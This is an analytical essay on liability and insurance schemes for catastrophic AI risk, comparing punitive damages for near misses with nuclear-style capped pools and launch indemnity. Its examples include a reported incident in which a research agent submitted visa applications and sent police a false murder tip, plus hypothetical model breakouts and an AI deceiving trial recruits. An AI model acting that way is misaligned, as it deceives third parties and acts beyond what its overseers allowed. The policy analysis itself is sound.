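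Weil's insurance requirement would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the model could do, and before deploying it the developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover that amount or investors to put up the capital. Weil thinks this would help with developers who don't believe in catastrophic risk, because it would give a cautious outsider a say. But his understanding was that policies topped out at around $10 billion. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) accept that insurers cannot currently cover extreme AI catastrophes. They propose bonds whose investors would lose money if a defined disaster occurred, and estimate that these might initially provide $350 million to $500 million. Punitive damages would address the risk beyond what the market could cover.

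### How the formula works

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that one plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, either because the bill would bankrupt it or because the catastrophe would leave no working courts. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation. CT is the total payable harm expected from the developer's conduct, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share of that harm.

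EP and EA are elasticities, which compare two percentage changes. EP measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when the developer takes precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the payable harms.

The punitive damages for each kind of injury depend on the elasticity of preventing it. Suppose a developer's models cause equal amounts of harm by breaking out of tests and by giving bad medical advice. Preventing breakouts has an elasticity of 1, while better medical advice does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so its elasticity is 0. The average is 0.5, so a breakout victim gets twice the punitive damages that the victim's share of the harm alone would justify, and a badly advised patient gets none. The developer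 can reduce its punitive damages only by preventing breakouts in ways that also make a catastrophe less likely.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. When honest recruitment fails, it deceives and coerces people into joining. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the compensation for their own harm.

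Those awards add up to $2 billion, which is the right total only if the harmful trial was certain to happen. If deploying such a system led to a harmful trial one time in ten, the company would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make the company pay for the full risk, the court would have to set CT at the harm expected beforehand, $1 million, which would make each award ten times larger. The formula defines CT this way, but Weil also suggests that courts could estimate the harm the system had actually done, which would again make the expected payment too low.

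N is much harder to estimate. Weil would have experts list the ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would test how likely the model was to be capable of it and how likely it was to do it if capable, then multiply both probabilities by the harm. The total is a lower bound, because no list would be complete. Juries would have to base their estimate on what a reasonable developer should have known when it trained or released the model. American wrongful-death law generally doesn't compensate for the value of a life to the person who lost it, so, taken literally, damages for quick and painless human extinction would be zero. Weil would have legislators change the law to count that value.

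### The example with punitive damages

Suppose that smaller breakouts, each causing $200 million in harm, happen once every 50 years on average, and that the precaution halves both their frequency and the chance of the $500 billion accident.

Without the precaution, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of $450 billion in damage beyond the developer's assets, so N is $450 million a year. Near misses cause an average of $4 million in harm a year, so CT is $4 million. When one happens, the combined CP of its victims is $200 million, or 50 times CT. There is only one kind of near miss, so EP equals EA and the elasticities cancel. The punitive damages are $450 million × 50, or $22.5 billion. With the precaution, N and CT both halve, so the punitive damages for each near miss are still $22.5 billion, but near misses happen half as often.

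| Developer's expected cost per year | No precaution | Precaution halves both risks | Precaution halves only the catastrophe, and the court knows | Precaution halves only the catastrophe, and the court doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | $450 million | $225 million | $225 million | $450 million |
| Compensation for near misses | $4 million | $2 million | $4 million | $4 million |
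| Payout after the catastrophe | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total | $504 million | $352 million | $354 million | $579 million |

The precaution halves both risks and so reduces the developer's expected payments by $252 million a year. Society saves the same amount, including $2 million from fewer near misses, so the developer buys the precaution. The arrangement also corrects the decision about whether to run the model, because the developer will now do so only if the benefit exceeds the full cost to society, $352 million a year.

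The last two columns show why the court's information matters. Suppose the precaution were a containment system that stopped only the worst breakouts and left the smaller ones as frequent as before. Under the formula, a well-informed jury would halve N and charge $11.25 billion for each near miss, which would make the precaution worthwhile. A jury that did not know about the system, or did not believe it worked, would charge $22.5 billion whether or not the developer had installed it. The developer would then save only $25 million by installing it, as under plain strict liability, and would refuse to spend the $100 million.

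The developer would have strong reason to tell the jury about such a system, but would have difficulty showing that it works. Near misses would be just as common as before, and the catastrophe would almost certainly not have happened with or without the system. The plaintiffs could hire experts to call it useless, and no accident record could show whether those experts were right.

The plan also does little for the victims of the catastrophe. The $22.5 billion would go to people who together lost $200 million, although Weil would divert part of it to an AI safety fund. If the catastrophe happened soon afterward, its victims would divide about $27 billion instead of $50 billion.

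### The constitutional limit on punitive damages

American courts would probably strike down a $22.5 billion award of this kind under current law. The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle claims against a customer after a fatal crash, which exposed him to a judgment far above his policy limit. Utah's highest court upheld $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The Supreme Court overturned the award 6–3 and held that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy constitutional due process.

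The punitive award in the running example is 112.5 times the compensation. If the court allowed nine times the compensation, or $1.8 billion, the precaution would save the developer only $45 million a year, so the developer would not take it. The limit might be even lower, because the Supreme Court has said that a smaller ratio may be the most due process allows when compensation is substantial. In the State Farm case, it suggested roughly one to one. At that ratio, the precaution would save the developer $29 million, hardly more than under plain strict liability. The jury in the Tesla Autopilot case awarded punitive damages of less than five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

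The decision compares punitive damages with the "harm, or potential harm, to the plaintiff", which seems to help Weil, but nearly all of N is potential harm to other people. The Court said that judges may not use punitive damages to decide "other parties' hypothetical claims". It also rejected an argument much like Weil's. The Utah court had relied on testimony that State Farm would face punishment for at most one in 50,000 of its secretive acts, which would justify a very large penalty when it was caught. The Supreme Court found that the Utah court's reasons had nothing to do with whether the award was reasonable or proportionate.

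Weil replies that some precedents support high ratios. He also told Filan that a statute announcing the awards in advance would give companies the fair warning that due process requires. That answers the objection about notice, but a penalty can still be disproportionate even if the company had clear warning of it.

State law is a separate obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be difficult to prove against a developer that had followed industry practice. Weil would drop this requirement, because the case for deterrence depends on how much harm escapes liability, whatever the defendant's state of mind. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, and courts have not adopted it. Weil thinks judges are unlikely to adopt his either, and says that legislatures almost never pass laws that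 make suing easier. He is more hopeful about the proposal's chances in a future crisis in which lawmakers are considering bans on AI development, because making companies pay for the risks they create would then look moderate.

The first of four criticisms in Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) is that this use of punitive damages is unprecedented and would require a major change across all of tort law. Weil agrees that changing the rule only for AI would be strange. But he expects a general change to have little effect on other industries, because regulation already displaces many lawsuits over other catastrophic risks, such as those from nuclear power.

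### Whether there will be near misses to punish

Trout's second criticism is that injuries correlated with a catastrophe may be hard to find. According to Weil, if there are 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the most a company could pay, but if there are only ten, punitive damages can't address the most extreme risks.

The running example has 20 near misses per catastrophe, so punitive damages could cover an accident of about $1 trillion. They could not do so if near misses happened less often than about once in 110 years, because the damages for each one would have to exceed $50 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof for the near miss as well as for the catastrophe.

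Filan was particularly worried about very capable systems, which might behave well or do something terrible, with little in between. Weil replied that a slightly different version of the same system might well fail in a smaller way, and the developer could not be sure beforehand which version it had built. He gave the example of a system that scams people to gather resources for a takeover but gets caught. He added that near misses don't have to happen for the policy to work, because developers who expect to pay for them should take enough care to avoid most of them. But he accepted that some kinds of catastrophe may have no smaller version, and that these would need other policies. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he suggests considering government approval of new models, like the approval of new drugs.

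Another problem is that a worrying failure may do almost no harm, as recent incidents suggest. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's research agents tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete, so officials never processed them, and the police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered both incidents months later while searching old logs. The incidents showed how its agents could behave, but nobody lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Weil's formula could still produce a large award for a tiny injury, but the ratio of punitive damages to compensation would then be far higher than in State Farm.

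#### Preventing the warning but not the disaster

A developer could also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In a forum comment, Weil acknowledged this danger and said it was why the formula had to weight the elasticities heavily.

Suppose the developer finds a cheap filter that halves the number of $200 million near misses and does nothing else. If the jury understands this, N stays the same while CT halves, so each punitive award doubles from $22.5 billion to $45 billion, and the filter saves the developer only $2 million a year in compensation. But if the jury assumes that fewer near misses mean a safer model, the punitive award stays at $22.5 billion and the developer saves $227 million a year, although the risk of catastrophe hasn't changed.

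Even a perfectly informed jury could not fully prevent this. If the filter reduced near misses to one in 500 years, the formula would set punitive damages at $225 billion. The developer could pay only $50 billion, so its expected payments for near misses would fall from $454 million a year to $100 million. A strong enough filter would therefore let the developer avoid most of the charge without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

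### Whether juries could estimate the risk

Trout's third criticism is that courts would estimate these correlations inconsistently and ad hoc, without using all the available information. Weil accepts that this is hard, but argues that regulators have to make similar estimates, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be, and without a jury's advantage of having seen a failure. He prefers punitive damages to a tax on AI because, unlike a ton of carbon dioxide, a model of a given size does not pose a standard amount of risk.

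In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil also argues that liability can work even when experts disagree deeply about the risk. That is true of compensation, because a court only has to measure the injury that occurred. The argument is much weaker when applied to punitive damages for a catastrophe that never happened, because the award depends on how likely the jury thinks the catastrophe was. If a jury thought the chance of the $500 billion accident was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, it would award $2.25 billion instead of $22.5 billion. The smaller award would be too low to make the precaution worth buying, because the developer would have to expect to pay about $7.3 billion for each near miss.

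Weil told Filan that juries could be very inaccurate as long as they were right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. The developer's limited assets weaken this reply. Suppose nine juries in ten awarded no punitive damages and the tenth awarded $225 billion. The average award would be correct, but the developer could pay at most $50 billion, so its average payment would be about $5 billion, which is too little to make it buy the precaution.

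One alternative is to give juries less discretion. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula that raises punitive damages for each item on a checklist that applies to the failure, such as whether the system was improving itself. Weil finds the checklist arbitrary and points out that many of the items aren't yes-or-no questions. But he would support a legislature enacting a formula if someone found one that was accurate and easy to apply.

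Most cases would probably never reach a jury. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement. People who together lost $200 million might accept a $2 billion settlement instead of spending years pursuing $22.5 billion. If the developer expected such a settlement, the precaution would no longer be worth its cost. The 2025 paper also describes how uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine makers, day care providers and local governments struggling to buy insurance. Weil's insurance requirement would be harder to meet if insurers reacted to unpredictable punitive awards in the same way.

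Trout's last criticism is that punitive damages would send developers such an unclear signal that they might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. In the example, a legal team that halved the chance of losing each case would be worth up to $227 million a year, nearly as much as the precaution. The developer would still buy the precaution after hiring that team, but if the lawyers cut the chance of losing by three-quarters, the precaution would save only about $82 million a year and the developer would stop paying for it. Trout would instead have developers pay the government a fee based on their risk, a preference he repeated in his 2025 paper.

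### Problems that punitive damages would leave

*The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) lists several things that liability can't do well, though Weil still wants it to be the centerpiece of AI policy. One is getting developers to fund enough safety research. A developer that discovers a better way to control models bears the whole cost of the research, but its competitors can use the result. Even a developer that expected to pay for every risk it created would therefore invest too little in such research. Weil suggests supporting it with prizes and public subsidies.

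Weil also warns that developers could move to countries with weaker laws, which would leave more victims trying to enforce judgments abroad.

Governments are the hardest to deter with liability. The law often protects them from lawsuits, and Weil thinks officials respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages, which taxpayers would pay. If a government took over the leading AI developers, a $22.5 billion award would much less strongly influence the people deciding how carefully to test the next model.

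## Capped liability and an industry pool, as in nuclear power

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, every reactor owner in the United States must help pay for a nuclear accident after it happens, up to a fixed sum. Several proposals for AI copy parts of the act. Punitive damages for near misses, by contrast, would make one developer pay for a catastrophe before it happens.

### Why Congress capped the bill

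In 1954 Congress let private companies possess and use nuclear fuel, but insurers could not offer enough cover for a serious reactor accident. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes this as a significant obstacle to the new industry. Power companies and equipment makers told Congress they would probably stay out unless it limited their liability. Congress also wanted to be sure that money would be available to compensate victims of an accident.

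The original Act capped liability for one accident at $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 money. Insurers could offer only $60 million of that. The government provided the other $500 million as an indemnity, a promise to pay another party's liabilities.

### How a claim reaches the operator

Suppose a faulty valve releases radiation and a farmer downwind loses his herd. He might sue the utility that runs the plant, the valve's maker or the firm that designed the cooling system, and each might blame the others. Under Price-Anderson, the operator's financial protection also covers anyone else who is liable, so the money comes from the same place whichever of them he sues.

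The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) contrasts this with the international nuclear treaties, which make the operator alone liable, whether or not it was careless. The American Act leaves state injury law in place and changes only who pays. The term "exclusive liability", a rule that sends all claims to one party and bars suits against the others, describes the treaties better than the American system, though writers on AI often use it for the latter. The valve maker ends up paying nothing under either system.

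In the 1960s many states would have required people harmed by a nuclear accident to prove negligence. Congress therefore added a waiver of defences in 1966 for the worst accidents, legally termed "extraordinary nuclear occurrences". Once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares one, claimants have to show only their injury or damage, the amount of the loss, and the link to the radioactive material. Someone who develops cancer ten years later must still show that the radiation caused it.

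Since 1988 federal district courts have been able to take over all the liability cases from a nuclear accident. Without this, early claimants could empty the limited fund. Payments beyond 15% of the fund require a federal court to approve a plan that sets which claims are paid first.

### Who pays, and how much

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) give these figures for 2025:

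| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 reactors, up to $158 million each | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same reactors, about $7.9 million each | About $750 million |
| Cap | | About $16.3 billion |

Every site buys its primary policy from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies. A site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year, or about a fifth of a cent for each dollar of cover. The average for all sites is about $1.5 million a year.

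Reactor owners owe the second layer only after an accident has exhausted the first, which is why the legal term for these payments is retrospective premiums. Owners owe the same amount for each large reactor, whatever its safety record. The 95 reactors are the 94 now operating and one closed unit at San Onofre in California that still takes part.

No reactor has to pay more than $24.7 million a year, which limits the industry's payments to about $2.3 billion a year. Collecting the full amount would take more than six years, and victims might have to wait for the money. The limit protects the companies that have to pay. Arceneaux and colleagues examined a selection of these companies and found that the most they could afford was between $20 million and $50 million a year.

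If the damage exceeds the cap, Congress has to decide what to do. The Act promises "full and prompt compensation" and sets out a procedure for preparing a plan, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the Act does not specify where the money would come from. For large reactors, no federal fund backs the industry's $16.3 billion, so Trout and colleagues overstate what victims can count on when they describe the government as the third layer of the scheme.

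Damage could well exceed the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues collected the worst accidents that plant owners had modelled when renewing their licenses. The estimated economic cost outside the plant ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The Fukushima disaster in Japan cost more than $200 billion.

### From public indemnity to industry pool

Congress reduced the government's share gradually. From 1965, each dollar of private insurance above $60 million reduced the federal indemnity by a dollar. In 1975 Congress created the retrospective premiums, so every new reactor added a contributor to the pool. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the private layers passed $560 million and the indemnity for large reactors effectively ended. Since then the cap has risen and fallen with the size of the pool.

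The government's exit took 25 years and depended on the industry's growth. The pool also shrinks by $158 million for each reactor that leaves it, and the number of operating reactors in the United States fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

The old indemnity still applies to reactors below 100 megawatts, which owe no retrospective premiums. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a planned NuScale plant with six 77-megawatt reactors. One policy of at most $74 million would cover the whole plant, and the government would pay for any further damage up to $560 million.

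Government indemnity also survives at the Department of Energy, which must indemnify the contractors that run federal nuclear facilities, and their suppliers, for up to $16.6 billion per accident in the United States. Taxpayers would pay all of it. Because these contractors bear none of the damages, Congress relies on penalties to keep them careful. The Department can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowing and willful violations. A nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed its fees for the year.

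### What the system has paid

From 1957 to the end of 2018, insurers received claims for 243 alleged nuclear incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses. Most of the claims fell under policies that Price-Anderson requires. No accident's costs have exceeded the primary layer of insurance, so no reactor owner has had to pay a retrospective premium for another company's accident.

The largest case was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which began on March 28, 1979. By the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, insurers had money ready. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend. People sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a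 class action over residents' economic losses.

By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million, $42 million of it for claims and $29 million for expenses. The primary layer at the time of the accident was $140 million according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or $160 million according to Arceneaux and colleagues. By either figure, about half of it went unused.

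The payments after Three Mile Island are good evidence that an insurer can pay people quickly after an accident of modest size, but they are little evidence of what would happen after a catastrophe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so even the waiver of defences did not apply.

Cleaning up the plant took 12 years and cost about $973 million, far more than the claims. The NRC responded by requiring owners to insure their own sites, now for at least $1.06 billion each. They buy that cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the firms it insures. Several AI proposals use this mutual as their model.

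### Why the Supreme Court allowed the cap

An environmental group, a labor union, and people living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas challenged the cap. A federal trial judge agreed that it was unconstitutional because he thought it was arbitrary, encouraged carelessness, and took away victims' rights without giving them enough in return. The Supreme Court reversed his decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

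The justices treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless it is irrational. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, and limiting their liability was a sensible way to persuade them. The $560 million figure was not based on a forecast of the damage, but the Court accepted it because a disaster was unlikely and Congress had committed to act if losses exceeded the cap.

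In response to the concern that the cap would encourage carelessness, the Court said that the cap did not weaken the NRC's licensing of plants, and that a utility would probably suffer enormous losses of its own in an accident. The Three Mile Island accident nine months later supported the second point, because the cleanup cost almost 14 times as much as the liability claims.

The Court doubted that the Constitution required Congress to give victims anything in exchange for the cap, but found that they had received a fair substitute. They had an assured fund and, in a severe accident, did not need to prove fault. Without the Act, they might have won judgments against a bankrupt utility.

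A cap for AI would probably face the same lenient test, but the Court's answer on carelessness fits AI badly. No federal agency licenses frontier models. A developer whose model escaped and wiped out a hospital's records would lose customers and perhaps its reputation, but its own data centers could be undamaged, whereas a nuclear accident can wreck the operator's own reactor.

### Proposals to copy it for AI

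Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) comes closest to copying the nuclear system. Frontier developers would bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The law would require developers to insure against this liability.

Under strict liability, the developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent these accidents more cheaply than anyone else, and increasingly so as systems act with less direction from their users.

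If liability were exclusive to the developer, a hospital could not sue the startup that built an agent on the developer's model. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would not have to reserve money for the same accident under several companies' policies. As Trout and colleagues note, the designated party can usually still seek repayment from others, so the developer might recover something from a startup that had switched off the model's safeguards. Companies already shift some liability by contract. Sellers reports that Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed uncapped indemnities.

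The cap is the most controversial part because it looks like a gift to the industry. Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays. If lawmakers set the cap well above the developer's assets and required insurance up to the cap, more money would be at stake than is now. He also argues that without a cap, premiums would be too high for anyone to pay.

He also suggests that liability far above roughly $200 billion would only make developers do less, not take more care. He offers that figure as an illustration and doesn't derive it. Doing less could be an improvement, because the developer in the running example runs any model that earns it more than $50 million a year, while society would want it to run only those that earn at least $350 million.

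Compulsory insurance, unlike liability, would also make developers pay before any accident, whatever their managers believe about the risk. This matters because the developers that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and so the least likely to respond to a distant threat of damages.

#### A mutual owned by its competitors

In a 2025 paper, Trout proposes that lawmakers require only a few developers to insure against specified catastrophes, for perhaps $2 billion or more each. He would not let them use a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company, because it would do little to challenge the parent's view of the risk. He doubts that enough outside insurers would offer cover at that level, so he would encourage developers to form a mutual. Lawmakers could lend weight to this by threatening to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly,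 which would cost the developers more.

A mutual returns any surplus to its members, so it should charge less than a commercial insurer. Its members could also lend it engineers who understand frontier models. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues made the mutual part of a larger plan. Under that plan, established insurers would contribute expertise but could not be expected to supply most of the money.

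In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) present the mutual mainly as a way to govern the industry. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. The three argue that lawsuits do this badly because most end in a settlement drafted by lawyers and few produce an expert investigation of what went wrong. They work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the growth of AI insurance.

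A mutual of five developers can pay victims only what those five can contribute. A $2 billion policy would cover 0.4% of the $500 billion accident. A catastrophe might also frighten investors and customers away from all five developers at once, just when the mutual needed to collect from them.

#### Making rivals pay the rest

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making frontier developers liable for one another's catastrophes. The developer that caused the accident would pay first. If the damages exceeded what it could pay, or another set amount, the other developers would have to cover the excess. Friedman calls this shared residual liability and models it on state insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the policyholders of a failed competitor.

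Under nuclear law, operators owe the same amount for each reactor, but here each surviving AI developer's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating that risk from figures such as computing power and AI revenue, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses a formula to set what banks pay for deposit insurance.

He hopes that developers would then monitor one another, form a mutual insurer, or share tools for controlling models. At present, a developer that diverts computing power from new capabilities to safety may fall behind a rival that doesn't. If the rival's accident could cost the first developer billions, that developer has a reason to give away its safety methods and to want both companies to be careful. The scheme would work with either negligence or strict liability, and could add a layer of coverage above ordinary insurance if that became available.

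### Deciding what counts as a covered occurrence

All these plans need a definition of the accidents they cover. That definition determines whom victims can sue, whether they must prove fault, which policy pays, and when rivals owe money. Trout suggests combining tests for the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), and what was harmed (such as a power grid). California and New York already include versions of most of these tests in their definition of "catastrophic risk".

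It may take months to learn whether an accident exceeds a damage threshold. Suppose the law covered accidents above $1 billion. A cyberattack might seem to have cost $600 million when the first victims sued the company using the AI system. If later claims raised the total to $1.4 billion, exclusive liability would require the first victims to file new suits against the developer.

Including events that "easily could have" caused a catastrophe would cover the $200 million breakouts from the running example. It would also require someone to estimate how close each breakout came to disaster, which is almost what Weil would ask juries to do. In nuclear law, the NRC decides whether an accident is extraordinary. An AI agency could make the similar decision for breakouts, but the United States would have to create that agency or expand an existing one.

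Whether the developer wants an event to fall under the scheme would depend on the size of the loss. It would after a $500 billion accident, because the cap would apply, but after a near miss it would rather face a negligence claim that it might win. Tran expects disputes over what qualifies as an insurable "AI incident" and over how liability should vary with its severity.

Lawmakers would also have to decide when several losses count as one accident. If thousands of agents running the same model commit small frauds for a year, a court could count one occurrence or thousands. With a cap on each occurrence, that decision could change the total cap by hundreds of billions of dollars. A similar problem arises in nuclear law. The Congressional Research Service calculates that simultaneous releases from three reactors at one site would raise the cap from $16.3 billion to $47.8 billion.

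### The example with a $100 billion cap

Suppose Congress caps liability at $100 billion and ensures the full amount is available. The developer still has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing the $500 billion accident, and a $100 million precaution would halve that chance.

If one insurer covers the developer and can see whether it has taken the precaution, the fair premium is $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it, so taking it saves the developer $50 million a year. That is twice what the developer would save with no insurance, when it has only its own $50 billion to lose, but still only half of what the precaution costs.

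Now suppose there is no insurer and five developers, each with $50 billion, share the bill equally. Each would owe $20 billion after the accident. The precaution cuts the chance of that payment by 1 in 2,000, which saves each developer $10 million a year on average.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving to the developer that takes the precaution | Combined yearly saving to its four rivals | Paid to victims after the accident |
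|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $25 million | $0 | $50 billion |
| $100 billion cap, insurer prices the precaution | $50 million | $0 | $100 billion |
| $100 billion cap, five equal shares | $10 million | $40 million | $100 billion |
| $100 billion cap, shares match each developer's actual risk | $50 million | $0 | $100 billion |
| No cap, rivals pay up to everything they own | $25 million | $100 million | $250 billion |

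The equal pool doubles what the victims receive, but it gives the developer less reason to be careful. Its exposure falls from $50 billion to $20 billion because its rivals pay the other four-fifths. The effect is much stronger in nuclear power, where a utility with a single reactor would pay only about 1% of the total if that reactor caused a maximum claim. The pool by itself therefore gives the utility almost no reason to prevent the accident.

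The pool also gives developers a reason to police one another. Suppose the precaution cost $40 million instead of $100 million. No developer would buy it alone to save $10 million. But if all five faced the same risk and agreed to adopt it, each would pay $40 million and save $50 million, $10 million from its own precaution and $10 million from each of the other four. A mutual that required the precaution for membership would leave every member better off, but the agreement would depend on inspections, because each member would still gain by secretly skipping the precaution.

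At the actual price, the same agreement would cost each member $100 million and save it $50 million. A well-run mutual that aimed only to save its members money would reject it. The cap would have to be $200 billion, Trout's illustrative figure, for the five together to break even. With that cap, each would owe $40 billion after an accident, most of what it owns.

Without a cap, Friedman's plan does better. The five developers could lose $250 billion between them, so one developer's precaution saves the group $125 million a year, and the rivals would gain by helping to pay for it. The rivals would have to organize this themselves, because the developer itself still saves only $25 million. The accident would also bankrupt all five, and it is hard to believe that a government would let that happen. If the rivals expected a rescue, they would have less reason to watch one another.

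Dividing the bill by risk works better than dividing it equally if each share in the $100 billion pool matches the developer's actual chance of causing an accident. The precaution would then reduce what the developer owed for its rivals' accidents as well as its own, saving it the full $50 million. But computing power and revenue measure how much a developer does, not how carefully it works. The precaution would change neither, so under a formula based on them the developer's share would stay the same and its saving would fall back to $10 million.

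A cap could also make the largest developers less careful. Suppose one belonged to a technology company with more than $500 billion that a court could reach. Under plain strict liability, the company would face the whole loss, so it would spend the $100 million on the precaution to save $250 million a year. A $100 billion cap would reduce the saving to $50 million, and the company would stop taking the precaution. Trout's condition that the cap must exceed what developers can pay is therefore essential, and a $100 billion cap would not meet it for the richest companies.

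### How closely AI resembles nuclear power

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, call nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries they studied. Both technologies are useful but could cause more damage than their makers could pay for, and in both cases someone has to decide before a disaster who is liable. *Catastrophic Liability* concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear one.

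The pool is the hardest part of the nuclear system to apply to AI. It spreads $15 billion over 95 reactors, or $158 million each. For five AI developers to reach $100 billion, each would have to pay $20 billion, more than 120 times the share per reactor. If they paid at the same pace as nuclear retrospective premiums, each would owe about $3.1 billion a year for more than six years, and victims would depend on all five staying in business. Losing one developer would shrink the pool by a fifth, compared with about 1% when a reactor closes.

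Insurers prefer to cover many similar risks that are unlikely to cause losses at the same time, with losses that have a clear time, place and cause. The nuclear industry already falls short of this, and Arceneaux and colleagues list its "very small spread of risk" among the traditional obstacles to insuring it. AI companies are a worse fit because there are fewer of them and their products are less alike, yet those products may share weaknesses. A new way of bypassing one model's safeguards might work on several, so the companies meant to pay for one another's accidents could have accidents at the same time.

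Rivalry between AI developers also makes it harder for them to police each other. Utilities lose few customers by teaching each other how to prevent a meltdown. But an AI developer inspecting a competitor would see how the competitor trains and tests its best models, and could use safety objections to delay a release. A mutual in which a few companies set the terms on which they may all operate would also invite Sacks's accusation that developers want a cartel.

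A radiation release is also easier to recognize than most harm from AI. Instruments can detect it and trace its spread, and it starts at a licensed building with a known owner. An escaped model's activity might look like an ordinary criminal's cyberattack for weeks. Some AI accidents would be easy to identify, such as when a developer's own logs show a model leaving its test environment and entering a hospital's network. A pool limited to such accidents would be much easier to run than one covering everything AI might do, but it would leave out the gradual and widely shared failures that existing law also handles badly.

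The nuclear system depends on the NRC's power to license every plant. An owner cannot run a reactor without carrying the required insurance and promising to pay retrospective premiums. Kierans and colleagues see Price-Anderson as a model for using liability caps to encourage voluntary safety standards, enforced through federal certification. But American reactor owners could never choose to give up the cap and operate without a license.

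Congress could require any company that trained a model using more than a certain amount of computing power to join an AI pool. The California and New York laws use such a threshold for their reporting duties. Congress would still need someone to check how much computing power companies used, collect the money and stop any company that refused to join. A foreign developer that released its model for free download could stay outside the pool even if Americans used the model, while its competitors in the pool paid for one another's accidents.

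In 1957 Congress could also demand insurance in return for a liability cap, because companies were reluctant to build reactors without one. AI developers are already spending enormous sums without a cap. They might accept a pool in exchange for one if lawmakers were about to impose unlimited strict liability. But under today's uncertain law they have a good chance of paying nothing, whereas a pool could bill each of them up to $20 billion.

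## Government cover above a ceiling, as in space launch

A government can pay far more than a pool of five AI developers can, and in a few industries governments have offered to help pay for losses that exceed private insurance. American law provides for this in commercial rocket launches. The launch company insures up to an amount that regulators calculate, the government may pay claims above that amount up to a second limit, and the company is liable for anything beyond the second limit.

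### How the launch rules divide a loss

Congress created the arrangement in 1988. eCFR's *Part 440—Financial Responsibility* bars a company from launching until it has shown the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, that it can pay for a set amount of harm. Companies usually show this with insurance, though money in escrow also counts.

The government's layer covers up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. The Government Accountability Office estimated this limit at about $3.1 billion in 2017. Consumer prices have risen by about a third since then, so the limit is now roughly $4 billion.

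| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one launch |
|---|---|---|
| Required insurance | The launch company's insurers | The FAA's estimate of "maximum probable loss", up to $500 million for outsiders and $100 million for government property |
| Government layer | The Treasury, if Congress votes the money | Up to about $4 billion more, for outsiders' claims |
| Everything above | The launch company, or whoever else is liable | No limit |

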